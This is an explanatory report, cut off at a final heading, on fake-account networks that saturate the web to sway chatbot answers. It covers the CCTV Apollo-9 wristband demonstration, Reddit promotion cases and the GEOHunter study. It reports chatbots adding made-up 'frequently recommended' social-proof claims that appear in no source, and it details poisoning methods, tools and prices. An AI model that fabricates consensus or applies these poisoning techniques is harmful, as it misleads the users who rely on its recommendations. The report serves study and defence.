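# Keyword saturation attacks: how networks of fake accounts create false consensus for language models

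## What a keyword saturation attack is and how it reaches a language model

A keyword saturation attack is an attempt to make a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, present a planted idea as common opinion. The attacker controls many accounts that pose as unrelated people and uses them to repeat one association, usually between a name and a quality. Marketers and propagandists have long used fake crowds to influence people directly. Chatbots are a newer target, and they combine many web pages into one answer that people may read without opening any of the pages.

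In a hypothetical case, the maker of a little-known skin spray called Ostrelle hires an agency with 300 accounts on forums, question-and-answer sites and blog platforms. For six weeks, the accounts post in threads about eczema, shaving rash and sunburn. Their tone ranges from chatty to clinical, but they all repeat the phrase "Ostrelle is the best for sensitive skin". A month later, a woman with a rash asks a chatbot which spray to buy. The chatbot searches the web, finds the phrase on four of the ten pages returned, and describes Ostrelle as "widely considered the best option for sensitive skin". She has never seen any of the accounts, and they may have had almost no human readers.

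Companies have tried something close to this. Koebler (2026) reported in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* that sellers of peptides (short protein fragments) had spammed a Reddit forum for "biohackers" to influence both systems.

### The definition, and the names in use

The attack has three parts: coordination, repetition of an association, and a concealed common origin. Coordination means that one party plans the posts. That party may use a bot network, in which software runs most of the accounts, or an agency that pays people to write the posts. The association can be as simple as a brand name that keeps appearing beside "sensitive skin", without an argument or even a full claim. Concealing the common origin passes off organised promotion as spontaneous support, which is usually called astroturfing.

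The attack does harm because it conceals that one agency runs all 300 accounts. Posts from 300 people who had each tried the spray and liked it would be decent evidence about the spray, but the agency's posts are only evidence that Ostrelle spends money on marketing. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that pooled judgments can beat experts, an effect called the "wisdom of crowds", only if people form them independently. The 300 posts change the apparent consensus, meaning the share of visible posts that agree, but they don't change public opinion, meaning the spread of views in a defined population.

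A campaign can be a keyword saturation attack even if its claims are true, and Ostrelle might be a good spray. In *GEOHunter*, a study of paid articles on Chinese platforms, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) follow the Chinese rule that advertising must be identifiable. Under that rule, an unlabelled article for a paying client is covert advertising even if every word is accurate. The pattern of posts also doesn't show who is to blame because, as they point out, a brand may buy "distribution" without knowing how the agency carries it out.

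The practice has no settled name, and the terms in use differ slightly in meaning. "LLM grooming" (LLM is short for large language model) comes from work on propaganda. The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) lists LLM grooming and "mass saturation" as separate possible explanations for the Pravda network, a set of pro-Kremlin websites. *LLM Grooming* (Danet, 2025) defines the term narrowly as the contamination of training data, and broadly to include malicious prompts and the pages a chatbot looks up as well. It also distinguishes grooming from classical data poisoning, which corrupts datasets that developers have curated. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) treats "AI grooming" and data poisoning as the same thing and applies both terms only to false claims, which would exclude a truthful but covert campaign.

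In China the attack is called "poisoning", a term that spread after the state broadcaster showed chatbots recommending an invented wristband. Caixin Global's *How gamed AI answers can lead investors astray* (2026) describes it as flooding the internet with false information to manufacture consensus, and an article on the World Internet Conference's site (2026) uses the term "GEO poisoning". Schroeder and colleagues write of a "synthetic consensus", though they mostly discuss human audiences and fleets of AI agents. Forrester's *A Hidden Risk in AI Discovery*, a warning to marketers based on hypothetical cases, uses the term "directed bias attack" for cases in which the repeated phrase insults a competitor.

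### Two routes into an answer

A language model predicts text. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers produce those probabilities by training: they run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights, billions of numbers written together as $\theta$, to make this sum as small as they can:

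$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token that actually came next in the text. If 300 posts follow "the best spray for sensitive skin is" with "Ostrelle", the sum contains that continuation 300 times, and each occurrence raises its probability slightly. The formula has no term for who wrote the posts, so they have this effect even though one agency wrote them all.

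Many chatbots also search for pages and write one answer from them. A chatbot or search service that does this is called an answer engine, and the fetching step is called retrieval. In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) write the answer $y$ as a draw from $p_\theta(y \mid E, q)$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $E$ is the retrieved pages, and $q$ is the user's question. An outsider who cannot change the question can still try to change $\theta$, by getting text into the training data, or $E$, by getting text into the search results. A researcher quoted in the World Internet Conference article describes retrieval poisoning "not as rewriting the AI's brain, but contaminating the materials it consults".

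Training is the slow route. For the Ostrelle phrase to end up in the weights, a good deal has to go right for the agency:

1. The posts must stay online until a crawler, a program that copies web pages, collects them. Moderators may delete them first, and some sites shut crawlers out.
2. They must get through the developer's filters, which try to discard spam and near-identical copies. Three hundred word-for-word posts might shrink to one.
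3. The association must be frequent enough, against everything else in the data, to move the weights. That is hard for a famous brand with years of coverage. For Ostrelle the planted posts may be nearly all there is, a situation that researchers call a data void.
4. It must last through the later rounds of training, in which developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant.
5. Someone must then ask a question that brings it out.

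This can take many months, because nothing happens until the developer trains a model on the new data and releases it. The result then lasts as long as that model is in use, and deleting the posts or banning the accounts does not undo it. Schroeder and colleagues write that fabricated stories "calcify" in the weights at the next retraining. The word is a good description of how long the result lasts, but it makes the process sound more certain than it is, given steps 2 to 4.

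Retrieval can work within days, and it has its own hurdles. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the risks of optimising content for chatbots, lay out the usual machinery, and in the example it would run like this:

1. A search engine must crawl the page and add it to its index.
2. The chatbot must run a search for this question at all, instead of answering from its weights.
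3. The page must match the question on some cheap test, such as shared keywords, and so become a candidate.
4. It must then score high enough on a finer measure of relevance to finish among the top $k$ pages, because only those go to the model.
5. The model must use it, in competition with the other pages and with whatever it learned in training.

The cut-off at $k$ makes retrieval sensitive to small changes in a page's score. If $k$ is ten, the eleventh page has no influence, but a slightly higher score can give it a great deal. The wording of the question matters too. Wen and colleagues gave seven OpenAI and Gemini models 30 questions and a paraphrase of each, then compared the websites cited. With the Gemini models, every paraphrase changed the set of sites. A single planted page may therefore be retrieved for one shopper but not the next, which partly explains why an operator would want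 hundreds of posts rather than one good one.

It is fairly easy to get a page onto the list of search results, because much of what search engines return is user-generated content that members of the public can write or edit. Luo and Chen collected the top ten results for 225 Chinese consumer questions and sorted them by who controls publication. At least 52% of the first-ranked pages could have been written by any account holder, and 74% of the questions had such a page in the top three. They note that a forum page is retrieved because of its host site's standing, even though anyone can write the text. The obvious Western example is Reddit, which Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) describes as one of the sources that chatbots cite most, according to company executives and outside studies.

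An attack through retrieval is also easier to undo than one through training. If Reddit deletes the threads or the answer engine blocks a site, later searches stop finding that content, at least until copies appear elsewhere. But the same post can reach a model by both routes. A thread that moderators remove in June may already be in a web archive that a developer trains on the following year.

Wen and colleagues compared five academic studies of how to influence these answers. All five assume that the doctored text is already among the retrieved pages, so they don't test the steps needed to get it there. From a high success rate in such a study, a brand manager can learn what happens once a doctored page is retrieved, but very little about how often such pages are retrieved.

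### What falls outside

The name "keyword saturation" most resembles keyword stuffing, an older trick in which a site owner repeats a phrase such as "sensitive skin" forty times on one page, hoping that a search engine will rank the page higher and people will click on it. A saturation attack spreads the phrase thinly across many pages, so no single page looks stuffed, and it doesn't need clicks. Tang and colleagues similarly distinguish search spam from articles written for chatbots. Search spam typically involves building or hijacking websites and the links between them, whereas an article written for a chatbot only has to be retrieved and can be published on a platform the engines already trust.

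Open advertising discloses who paid for it. If all 300 posts carried the words "paid for by Ostrelle", readers could discount them. It is less clear whether a chatbot would, since its summary can keep the praise and omit the label. Wen and colleagues worry that this kind of promotion will be hidden in the evidence and reasoning behind an answer, where rules written for banner ads and sponsored links are hard to apply.

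Generative engine optimization, or GEO, is writing or placing web content so that answer engines retrieve, cite or recommend it. If Ostrelle's maker publishes its allergy tests on its own site, under its own name, in plain language that a search system can match to questions, that is legitimate GEO. The term causes confusion because people use it for both the legitimate practice and its abuse. Luo and Chen define GEO as coordinated efforts to inject fake content. Wen and colleagues use it neutrally, and say that benign and malicious practitioners pursue the same objective, but benign ones limit themselves to what is true and verifiable. The neutral usage is better, but a saturation attack should not be defined by whether its content is true, because an agency could have 300 fake accounts post only accurate test results and still create a false impression that many people independently agree.

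Hidden instructions are a different kind of attack, in which someone plants text that addresses the model directly, such as an order to recommend one product and ignore the rest. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr showed in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* that crafted web pages or plugin descriptions can steer a model's choice this way, and called it a preference manipulation attack. It doesn't need a network of fake accounts, and it leaves an odd-looking command that a filter can search for, whereas plausible reviews contain no such command. News coverage often confuses the two kinds of attack. For example, the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media, introduces "AI poisoning" as the embedding of hidden instructions and then describes a campaign of made-up reviews.

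Real enthusiasm is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. If a television presenter praises the spray on Monday and thousands of people have posted the same phrase by Friday, that can look exactly like a campaign from the outside. Schroeder and colleagues concede that genuine grassroots activity also comes in bursts and is difficult to tell from malicious coordination, and *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) warns against treating every coordinated pattern as manipulation. The involvement of real people doesn't rule out a campaign either. In one of Forrester's hypothetical campaigns, actual bloggers all push the same storyline.

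Paid reviews can be part of an attack even when the reviewers mean what they say. Suppose Ostrelle's maker finds 300 buyers who love the spray and gives each of them $20 to post a review that includes the slogan. This is advertising if the reviewers disclose the payment and an attack if they don't, because the hidden payments make the reviews a misleading sample of customer opinion. Suppose 40 other customers had posted without prompting, and 24 of them were pleased, so that 60% of the visible reviews were favourable. The paid reviews raise that to 324 out of 340, or 95%, although nobody has lied about the spray or changed their mind, because the maker paid only satisfied customers to post. If the same 300 people had picked up the slogan from a television advert and posted it unasked, their wording would still share an origin, but they would have decided to post independently, and the reviews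 would count as real enthusiasm. A language model that has only the text of the reviews cannot distinguish these cases.

### Repeating, recommending and reporting a consensus

People tend to use "the chatbot fell for it" to describe three different outcomes. The model may repeat the association ("Ostrelle is marketed for sensitive skin"), recommend the product ("buy Ostrelle"), or make a claim about people ("most users say Ostrelle is best"). Only the last is a statement about public opinion. Evidence for one outcome is weak evidence for the others, because an answer can mention the spray in order to warn against it, or recommend it for its ingredients without saying what anyone thinks of it.

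What researchers count therefore matters. Tang and colleagues separately count how often answers cite the network's pages and how often they name its clients, and they trace individual cases in which an answer restates a particular claim. Luo and Chen count a success whenever a fake brand's name appears in the answer. Because an answer could name a brand without recommending it, they checked where the names appeared. In 99% of the 1,154 successes, the brand was in the numbered list of recommendations that the prompt had asked for. Naming a brand was almost always the same as recommending it in that experiment, but it may not be when the question is less specific.

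Models also sometimes make up claims about what people think. Luo and Chen took real web pages and replaced a real brand with a fake one, changing nothing else. When asked about screen protectors, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both recommended the fake brand and supported it with phrases that appeared nowhere in the doctored pages, such as "frequently recommended in V2EX-style technical communities" (V2EX is a Chinese technology forum). Across the experiment, answers that recommended the fake brand used such social-proof phrases 1.5 to 11 times as often as answers that didn't. So if a chatbot says everyone loves Ostrelle, the claim may come from 300 fake accounts, or from a single doctored page and popularity the model made up.

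## Case reports from consumer marketing

Most of what the public knows about these campaigns comes from journalists and forum moderators. In China, a television programme promoted a product that did not exist and showed viewers what chatbots then recommended. On Reddit, moderators have caught accounts promoting real products, but little is known about how the posts affected chatbots' answers.

### The Apollo-9 wristband

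On 15 March 2026, China Central Television (CCTV), the state broadcaster, used part of its annual consumer-rights gala to expose companies that sell places in chatbots' answers. A manager at one of these companies, surnamed Wang, told CCTV's reporters that his firm had served more than 200 clients in a year and could get a client into the top three on any AI platform. He said it had to keep publishing because the platforms changed their algorithms every week.

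An industry insider then showed the reporters how the business works. Huanqiu's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”?*, a repost of the broadcaster's own text, describes the steps. The insider bought a program called the Liqing GEO Optimization System from an online shop. He invented a smart wristband called Apollo-9 and entered its features, including "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level battery life". The program wrote more than ten promotional articles, with invented customer feedback and a score that ranked the wristband first in its industry. It then posted two of them through accounts he had prepared on self-publishing platforms.

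Two hours later, he asked one AI assistant what the Apollo-9 wristband was like. The assistant repeated both phrases and concluded that the wristband would suit older users and health enthusiasts. Its source was one of the articles posted that morning. Over three days, the insider used Liqing to post 11 more: eight "expert reviews", two "industry rankings" and one "user review". He then asked for smart health wristband recommendations without naming a product, and two assistants placed Apollo-9 high on their lists.

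News reports disagree about how long this took, mostly because they merge the two tests. Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, wrote that two models began recommending the wristband within hours of the upload of more than a dozen articles. Jungco (2026), in *China Probe*, also reported "within hours", while Caixin Global reported "within days". By the broadcaster's account, the recommendations took days, and the two-hour figure comes from an assistant that was asked about the product by name. The difference matters because a shopper who has never heard of Apollo-9 can't ask about it by name. City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* (2026) is one of the few English accounts to keep the two tests separate.

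The general question was also harder to influence than the one that named Apollo-9. The name was a data void, filled only by the insider's own pages, while a request for a good wristband brings in real products with real reviews, some of which Apollo-9 had to displace. That makes the second result more impressive, but it doesn't show that the 11 extra articles caused it. The broadcaster's text contains no report of anyone asking the general question when only two articles were online, and search engines had three more days to index those two. The insider may be right that assistants need many articles written from varied angles so that they can cross-check them, but the demonstration didn't test that claim.

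It is also unclear how often the trick failed. As Jungco points out, the broadcast did not name the two chatbots, and the broadcaster's text doesn't give the number of assistants the insider tried. Two successes out of two would suggest a much more reliable trick than two out of ten. ByteDance said that its chatbot, Doubao, was unaffected by such systems, and Alibaba said that the core reasoning of its Qwen model was unaffected, according to Cheng. Alibaba's statement could be true but irrelevant, since an attack through retrieval doesn't affect the model's reasoning.

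The broadcaster also had reasons to want a striking result, since a failed attempt would have made poor television. China Media Project's *AI poisoning* (2026) describes the segment as a staged demonstration and part of a coordinated state campaign on the subject. Four days before the gala, the Communist Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, had published a commentary that listed "model poisoning" among the dangers of AI. However, the blogger aritang reports that a creator on the video site Bilibili successfully repeated the trick with a different fake product the day after the broadcast.

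### What the assistants said after the exposure

The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* reports that some users were still getting recommendations for the Apollo-9 wristband a day after the broadcast. Within about a week, most chatbots were responding that the product was not real.

aritang attributes the correction to news coverage of the hoax, which became the main source of text about Apollo-9. If so, the assistants had not become any better at recognising planted articles. They were retrieving different pages, and the Bilibili creator's success fits that explanation. Developers may also have stepped in by hand, which an outsider would have trouble detecting. In either case the correction followed a prime-time exposé on national television, and an ordinary brand that buys the same service will almost never attract one.

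The Star also relays a Chinese report about such a brand, a boiler manufacturer in Qingdao that bought a six-month package from a GEO firm. The firm used AI to write articles around chosen keywords and posted them through thousands of accounts. During those six months, the manufacturer topped the list when users asked various assistants to recommend boiler brands. This case is closer to ordinary commerce than Apollo-9 because the company and its competitors are real. But the report doesn't include the assistants' answers from before the contract, and a well-known manufacturer might have been near the top anyway.

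### What the services cost

The Chinese services range from a cheap program that customers run themselves to a managed campaign for a publicly traded company. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) gives the price of an upvote on Reddit, which moves a post up the page.

| What the customer buys | Price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| The Liqing program used for Apollo-9 | 39.9 yuan (about $5) | aritang |
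| GEO packages, the dearest lasting a year and promising a top-three place | 299 to 6,600 yuan (about $40 to $900) | aritang |
| Three-month GEO subscriptions | 3,600 to 32,800 yuan ($520 to $4,765) | China Media Project |
| Shaping what chatbots tell investors about a company's earnings | about 50,000 yuan a quarter (about $7,000) | Caixin Global |
| Publication of one article on a third-party site | tens of yuan | Huanqiu |
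| One Reddit upvote | $0.02 | Novaknown |

These prices buy an attempt, which may fail. According to Caixin Global, the firms that serve listed companies guarantee that 80% to 90% of investors who ask a chatbot about a client's earnings will see the client's version. That is hard to believe, because the pages a chatbot cites can depend heavily on the wording of the question, which the seller doesn't control.

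Novaknown calculates that 20 votes, costing about 40 cents, will lift a planted Reddit post into the range of vote counts found among posts that chatbots quote. But the quoted posts may have earned both their votes and their citations by being useful, in which case buying votes would achieve much less.

The sums are still small compared with an advertising budget. The operator of the Liqing system, a man surnamed Li, told CCTV's undercover reporter that a large phone brand might spend over a hundred million yuan a year on advertising, so a rival could surely spare a few million for "poison". He said the brands are competing for five places in an answer, or ten at most. According to Huanqiu, he also confirmed that a company that can't raise its own ranking can pay to smear a competitor. CGTN, CCTV's English-language service, reported that some providers sell this.

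Estimates of the industry's size are close to useless. The Star cites a market-research firm that put China's GEO industry at almost 35 billion yuan in 2025. Jungco cites a figure of about 250 million yuan for the same year, which is about 140 times smaller. The two estimates presumably count different things, and neither separates covert from legitimate promotion.

### ReplyGuy and the earlier market on Reddit

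Marketers were planting posts on the discussion site Reddit before chatbots became the target. In 2024, 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* described ReplyGuy, a service that advertised itself as "the AI that plugs your product on Reddit". A customer entered a company name and web address, and the service suggested keywords. Its software then looked for matching conversations and replied from its own pool of Reddit and Twitter accounts. The examples on its site praised a text-to-voice product and a debt-consolidation programme.

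Reddit had banned most of the accounts that ReplyGuy's founder, Alexander Belogubov, had used as examples of the product. A Reddit spokesperson said the company would treat such activity as spam or content manipulation, both of which break its rules. Belogubov did not respond to 404 Media. Nobody tested whether a chatbot's answers changed. There was little reason to, because the aim at the time was to use Reddit's standing to rank high on Google.

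A promoter who wanted clicks from Google usually had to include a link, which moderators could easily spot. Pixel Envy's *Marketers Are Hoping Brand Mentions on Reddit Will Influence Chatbots* observes that with chatbots, a marketer no longer needs a link and only has to mention the brand favourably and often. The blog also reports a similar case on Wikipedia, where an employee of the marketing firm NP Digital added two mentions of a coffee company to the article on James Hoffmann. The page's revision history showed who had made the edits, whereas Reddit moderators usually have to guess who is behind a pseudonymous account.

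### Peptides on r/biohackers

In late May 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental pharmacology, stopped accepting separate posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Members can still discuss both in weekly threads. The moderators wrote that companies were using the forum for "AEO", or AI-engine optimization, another name for GEO. Their other reasons were a flood of AI-written posts and a sharp rise in interest in peptides.

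Both software and people seem to have run the accounts. Koebler writes that firms in this business use bots, sock puppets (false identities that one person controls) and people paid to promote brands. Some agencies have built communities whose members get rewards for promotional posts. Many of the accounts are "warmed up", meaning they have a history of ordinary posts. A moderator told Koebler that agencies also start threads with broad questions, such as whether vitamin D deserves the hype, which draw plenty of sincere replies. Brand names then appear among the replies. The accounts in this case therefore repeat a brand name in a favourable setting rather than a fixed slogan.

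Reddit replied that its rules prohibit spam and inauthentic content, and that its staff and automated tools remove such material "at massive scale". In the full statement, printed in Mashable's *AI is fueling Reddit's spam problem* (2026), Reddit adds that it will ask suspicious automated accounts to verify that a human is behind them, though this won't catch people who are paid to post. PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026), a detailed trade-press account, doesn't name any of the peptide sellers or include a reply from one.

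It also doesn't include an example of a chatbot's answer changing. The moderators inferred a motive from the posts they could see. The marketing firms' own advertising is better evidence of motive. Koebler found a company called RedRover offering "an army of agents publishing blog content & reddit posts" to get its clients cited by AI. Nobody has linked RedRover to the peptide posts, but its home page shows that firms sell this service openly.

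The moderators worried more about users' safety than about the quality of chatbots' answers. Teenagers had been posting on the forum about growing a few extra inches, and some of the compounds discussed there have been tested only on animals. One moderator feared that someone would buy a promoted product from a dubious seller and get hurt. PPC Land notes that the new rule doesn't affect older threads.

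### A skin spray, and some record labels

The Verge's *Can Reddit fend off a new wave of AI SEO spam?*, published in August 2026, opens with a case that closely resembles the hypothetical Ostrelle campaign. A Reddit user had asked whether anyone had tried a certain hypochlorous acid spray, a product often used for acne. One account replied no, but praised a similar spray from a company called Honeydew Labs. The reply gave the acid concentration, said that the National Eczema Association accepted the product, and mentioned sensitive skin. The same account had posted similar praise in other skincare forums and in threads about unrelated products.

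A member of r/SkincareAddiction, which has more than a million weekly visitors, warned other members about "marketing bots". A moderator then acted against the account and set a filter to hold any post mentioning Honeydew Labs for moderator review. Neither the company nor the account replied to The Verge, which could not establish whether the company, a marketing agency or software was behind the posts. The article documents one account, compared with the 300 that Ostrelle's maker had, and doesn't report a test of any chatbot.

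The poster's identity matters. If Honeydew Labs had nothing to do with the account, the filter now delays its real customers' posts because of something a stranger did. A rival could cause this on purpose by praising a competitor clumsily, though there's no sign that anyone did so in this case. Maya Adivi, one of the subreddit's moderators, admits to having become more suspicious of small brands in general. In another case Adivi dealt with, it was clear who was responsible because a marketing agency boasted of having "hijacked" the subreddit for a little-known Korean beauty brand.

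The moderators of r/indieheads, a music forum, found four accounts that they believed secretly belonged to independent record labels, and they contacted one of the labels. They then set up a verification scheme so that labels could take part under their own names, and dozens have joined. But The Verge could not tell whether those labels had been trying to influence chatbots. They may only have wanted to reach the fans who read the forum. The same doubt applies to many of the Reddit cases, since a post that praises a face cream to a million weekly visitors is worth writing even if no language model ever retrieves it.

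Reddit told The Verge that its improved detection tools were catching 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day. Google said that its systems keep search results "99% spam-free" and give Reddit no special preference. Both figures are of little help in estimating how much spam passes as genuine, because the companies can't count spam they don't detect.

### Possibility, activity and effect

Cause and effect are unusually easy to establish when a product is fictitious. Nobody had written about the Apollo-9 wristband before the insider did, so an assistant's praise for its quantum sensors could only have come from the planted articles. The same inference would fail for Honeydew Labs' spray, which a chatbot might recommend because of a covert campaign, the company's website, a shop listing or the opinions of satisfied customers.

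The same feature limits how far the result applies to other products. CCTV showed that a few articles could put an invented wristband into some assistants' answers during a few days in March 2026. A toothpaste brand trying to overtake Colgate would have to compete with decades of existing text, and the Apollo-9 case doesn't show how many articles that would take, or whether any number would be enough. The insider also didn't repeat his questions over several weeks, so the demonstration doesn't show how long the wristband would have stayed in the answers if CCTV hadn't reported on it.

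In the Reddit cases, it is hard even to identify a campaign. Vijeh, in *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?*, analysed 51,129 comments from six subreddits about knives. In threads where people asked what to buy, the 5% of accounts that mentioned brands most heavily wrote 11.3% of the brand mentions, against 7.9% expected by chance. For one brand the share was 31%, against an expected 8%. That looks like promotion, but the accounts were four and a half years old and active across 66 subreddits, like those in a comparison group. They could belong to people who love a particular knife, or they could be warmed-up accounts, which are meant to look ordinary. Vijeh concludes that the data show that brand mentions are concentrated, but not who, if anyone, paid for them.

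A campaign that once worked may no longer do so. Reddit was the site that ChatGPT, Perplexity and two Google services cited most in May 2026, according to data that the SEO company Semrush compiled for The Verge. But ChatGPT has been citing Reddit less, according to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026). A site can be cited less by one chatbot and still lead across several. Reddit's communications chief, Adam Collins, warned that brands have no guarantee of results if they treat the site as a way to "hack" their presence on AI platforms. Collins has an interest in discouraging them, but his point is sound. Marketers will keep flooding forums as long as their clients believe it works, so the volume of spam is a poor measure of its influence on chatbots' answers.

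Linking the posts to the chatbots' answers would require a record of what the chatbots recommended before the campaign, the same questions asked many times during it, and a way to trace each cited page back to the accounts that published it. Moderators lack the time and access to do this. Tang and colleagues did much of it for a network of promotional accounts on Chinese platforms.

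## A measured network of promotional accounts and the answers that cite it

Tang and colleagues, at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and Georgia Tech, studied both the accounts in one promotional network and the AI answers that cite them. Their program GEOHunter finds the accounts and collects their articles. A second program, GEOProbe, sends shoppers' questions to nine AI assistants and traces the pages they cite back to those accounts. Earlier audits had examined cited pages without identifying who produced them. Laboratory studies had shown that doctored text can raise a product's rank, but they had not found anyone doing this at scale.

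### From two purchased articles to 3,755 accounts

The researchers invented a company and paid a GEO vendor to publish two articles about it. They appeared under one account on Bilibili, which hosts articles as well as videos, and one on 360kuai, a platform run by the search company Qihoo 360. These are the only articles in the study known for certain to be placements, meaning articles that promote a paying client without saying so.

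GEOHunter started from those two accounts. It relies on placements having to name the product, even when they hide who paid for them.

1. The program collects an account's articles, and a language model picks out possible client names from the titles.
2. It discards generic and famous names. A usable name has to refer to one entity, appear word for word, be the thing the article is selling, and be rare in ordinary writing.
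3. It searches each platform for the name and records every account that has used it in a title.
4. It admits an account to the network if the account was still publishing in 2025 or later and shows at least one of three signs of coordination: it has posted about two or more clients, it shares an identical or similar title for the same client with another account, or it has posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.
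5. It repeats the process with the newly admitted accounts.

The researchers stopped searching a platform once the average yield of their last five searches fell below 15%, counting only searches that returned at least five accounts. The yield was the share of returned accounts that were new members of the network. For example, if a search for a client's name returned 20 accounts and three were new members, the yield was 15%.

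A low yield doesn't show how much of the network is still missing, so they estimated that separately with Chao2, a method ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If many accounts turned up in only one search, many others were probably missed. In its simplest form, Chao2 adds $Q_1^2/(2Q_2)$ to the number of accounts found, where $Q_1$ is the number found in exactly one search and $Q_2$ the number found in exactly two.

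Tang and colleagues also searched Baijiahao, Baidu's self-publishing platform, starting with client names they had found on Bilibili. They analysed only the accounts whose articles they had collected, and left out genuine news outlets.

| | Bilibili | Baijiahao | 360kuai | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts found by name | 8,525 | 2,647 | 508 | 11,680 |
| Admitted to the network | 2,397 | 1,067 | 291 | 3,755 |
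| Analysed | 1,457 | 248 | 280 | 1,985 |
| Articles collected | 417,943 | 246,758 | 67,926 | 732,627 |
| Inferred placements | 239,935 | 186,352 | 40,070 | 466,357 |
| Estimated share of reachable accounts found | 66% | 74% | 90% | |

The admission rule is less reliable than its 92.3% precision suggests. An annotator read the article lists of 72 Bilibili accounts and judged that 65 belonged to the network and seven were ordinary. The rule had admitted 60 of the network accounts and five of the ordinary ones, so 60 of its 65 admissions were correct. Admitting all 72 accounts would have given a precision of 90.3%. The researchers acknowledge that seven ordinary accounts are too few to tell how well the rule excludes such accounts, but it could admit a hobbyist who has reviewed two obscure brands.

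The count of placements is also an estimate. Only 11% of the placements name an identified client in the title. Software labelled the rest, using typical promotional wording, the account's history, and a classifier trained on a language model's judgments. A human annotator agreed with the labels on 89% of 153 articles. That is less impressive than it sounds, because two labellers who both call most articles promotional will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

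$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The reported kappa was 0.52, which implies a chance agreement of about 77%, so agreement on the labels was only about halfway between chance and perfect. The network clearly published many promotional articles, but the last few digits of 466,357 are unreliable.

### Ordinary products, ranked lists and few followers

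The network mostly promotes ordinary products and services. Among placements for clients that aren't nationally known brands, 36% promote consumer goods such as dehumidifiers and cat food. Health products make up 17%, financial services 14%, and beauty and education 13% each. Earlier studies of Chinese search spam had mostly found promotions for gambling, counterfeit goods and unlicensed pharmacies. The network also advertises its own trade, with 264 of its accounts publishing 2,628 articles promoting GEO services since 2025.

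The network's most common format is the listicle, an article that ranks or recommends products in a category. On Bilibili, listicles rose from 16% of placements in 2024 to 57% in 2025. This figure and the later Bilibili trends exclude accounts that mainly publish car makers' press releases. Most of the increase came from new accounts; among accounts with at least ten placements in both years, the median share of listicles rose only from 7% to 10%. By 2026, 63% of listicle titles included a "top" number of products and 51% included the year.

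The rise coincided with Chinese assistants adding web search, so the operators may have been writing for those assistants. But ranked lists with the year in the title also suit people using ordinary search engines.

The low follower counts are also ambiguous. The median network account on Bilibili had nine followers, compared with 913 for the 11 genuine news outlets the researchers found there. One account with a news-style name had published 915 articles for 44 clients but had three followers. Such accounts can't depend on a loyal audience, but people may still find their articles through Baidu. On Baijiahao, however, the median network account had thousands of followers.

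Most of these accounts seem to have been used for promotion from the start. On Bilibili, 68% published a placement as their first article, and 96% published one within 90 days of their first article. The network grew mainly by adding accounts. The number of active accounts on Bilibili rose from 349 in 2024 to 850 in 2025, while placements per active account rose only from 54 to 62. These figures may overstate the growth, because the researchers could count only accounts that still existed when they looked.

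### Coordination without proof of automation

The researchers tested whether accounts posted about the same client in the same weeks more often than expected by chance. They shifted each account's posting dates by a random number of weeks, which preserves the account's own posting pattern but breaks any alignment with the others. For the median niche client on Bilibili, another account also posted about the client in 61.5% of an account's active weeks, compared with 29.4% after shifting. The excess was statistically significant for 98 of 175 clients.

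This test risks being circular because accounts could be included in the network for posting on the same day. Tang and colleagues therefore repeated it without the accounts included for that reason alone, and 101 of 174 clients still exceeded chance. The evidence is weaker on 360kuai, where no client passed after a correction for the number of tests.

The copied titles are also hard to explain as coincidence. One template for an anti-wrinkle "top ten" appeared 751 times on 215 accounts. Two accounts on different platforms shared 737 titles, and 99% of the copies appeared within an hour of each other.

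These accounts are coordinated, but none of this shows that software ran them. One Baijiahao account published under the same titles as the Bilibili account that had published a purchased article, with a median gap of half a minute. That looks automated, but a person with two browser windows open could do it. The average active Bilibili account published little more than one placement a week in 2025, which a paid writer could easily do. The accounts may also have more than one operator. If a cat-food company hired two agencies, a search for its name would turn up both agencies' accounts.

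### One king and four queens

The study's most detailed case is a road-bike brand the paper calls Client 2. Between June 2024 and September 2026, 188 accounts published 1,185 placements naming it, 896 of them rankings. Many presented a hierarchy of bicycle makers called "one king and four queens", with the client as king. On Bilibili alone, 107 accounts used the phrase in the titles of 254 articles.

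The researchers asked Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, to rank road-bike brands. In two of three attempts, it described the same hierarchy and ranked the client first. Of the 98 references for Wenxin's answers, 51 mentioned the brand or the hierarchy in their titles.

In one of the two answers, Wenxin cited two articles that share a passage of 2,630 characters, one posted by a network account on Baijiahao and one on PCauto, a car website. In the second answer, it cited only the PCauto article. An auditor who checked only for known accounts would have missed the second answer's connection to the network.

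Gemini repeated the claim from an article the network posted on Bilibili. But Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

This is stronger evidence than a brand name alone in an answer, because a brand's general fame wouldn't explain such an odd phrase. However, the researchers could not establish which page supplied it to Wenxin or which of the two articles copied the other. The paper also doesn't establish who coined the phrase. If cyclists were already using it with another brand as king, the network may only have substituted its client's brand. Wenxin might also have recommended the client's bikes without the network's influence, in plainer words.

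### How the network reacted to exposure

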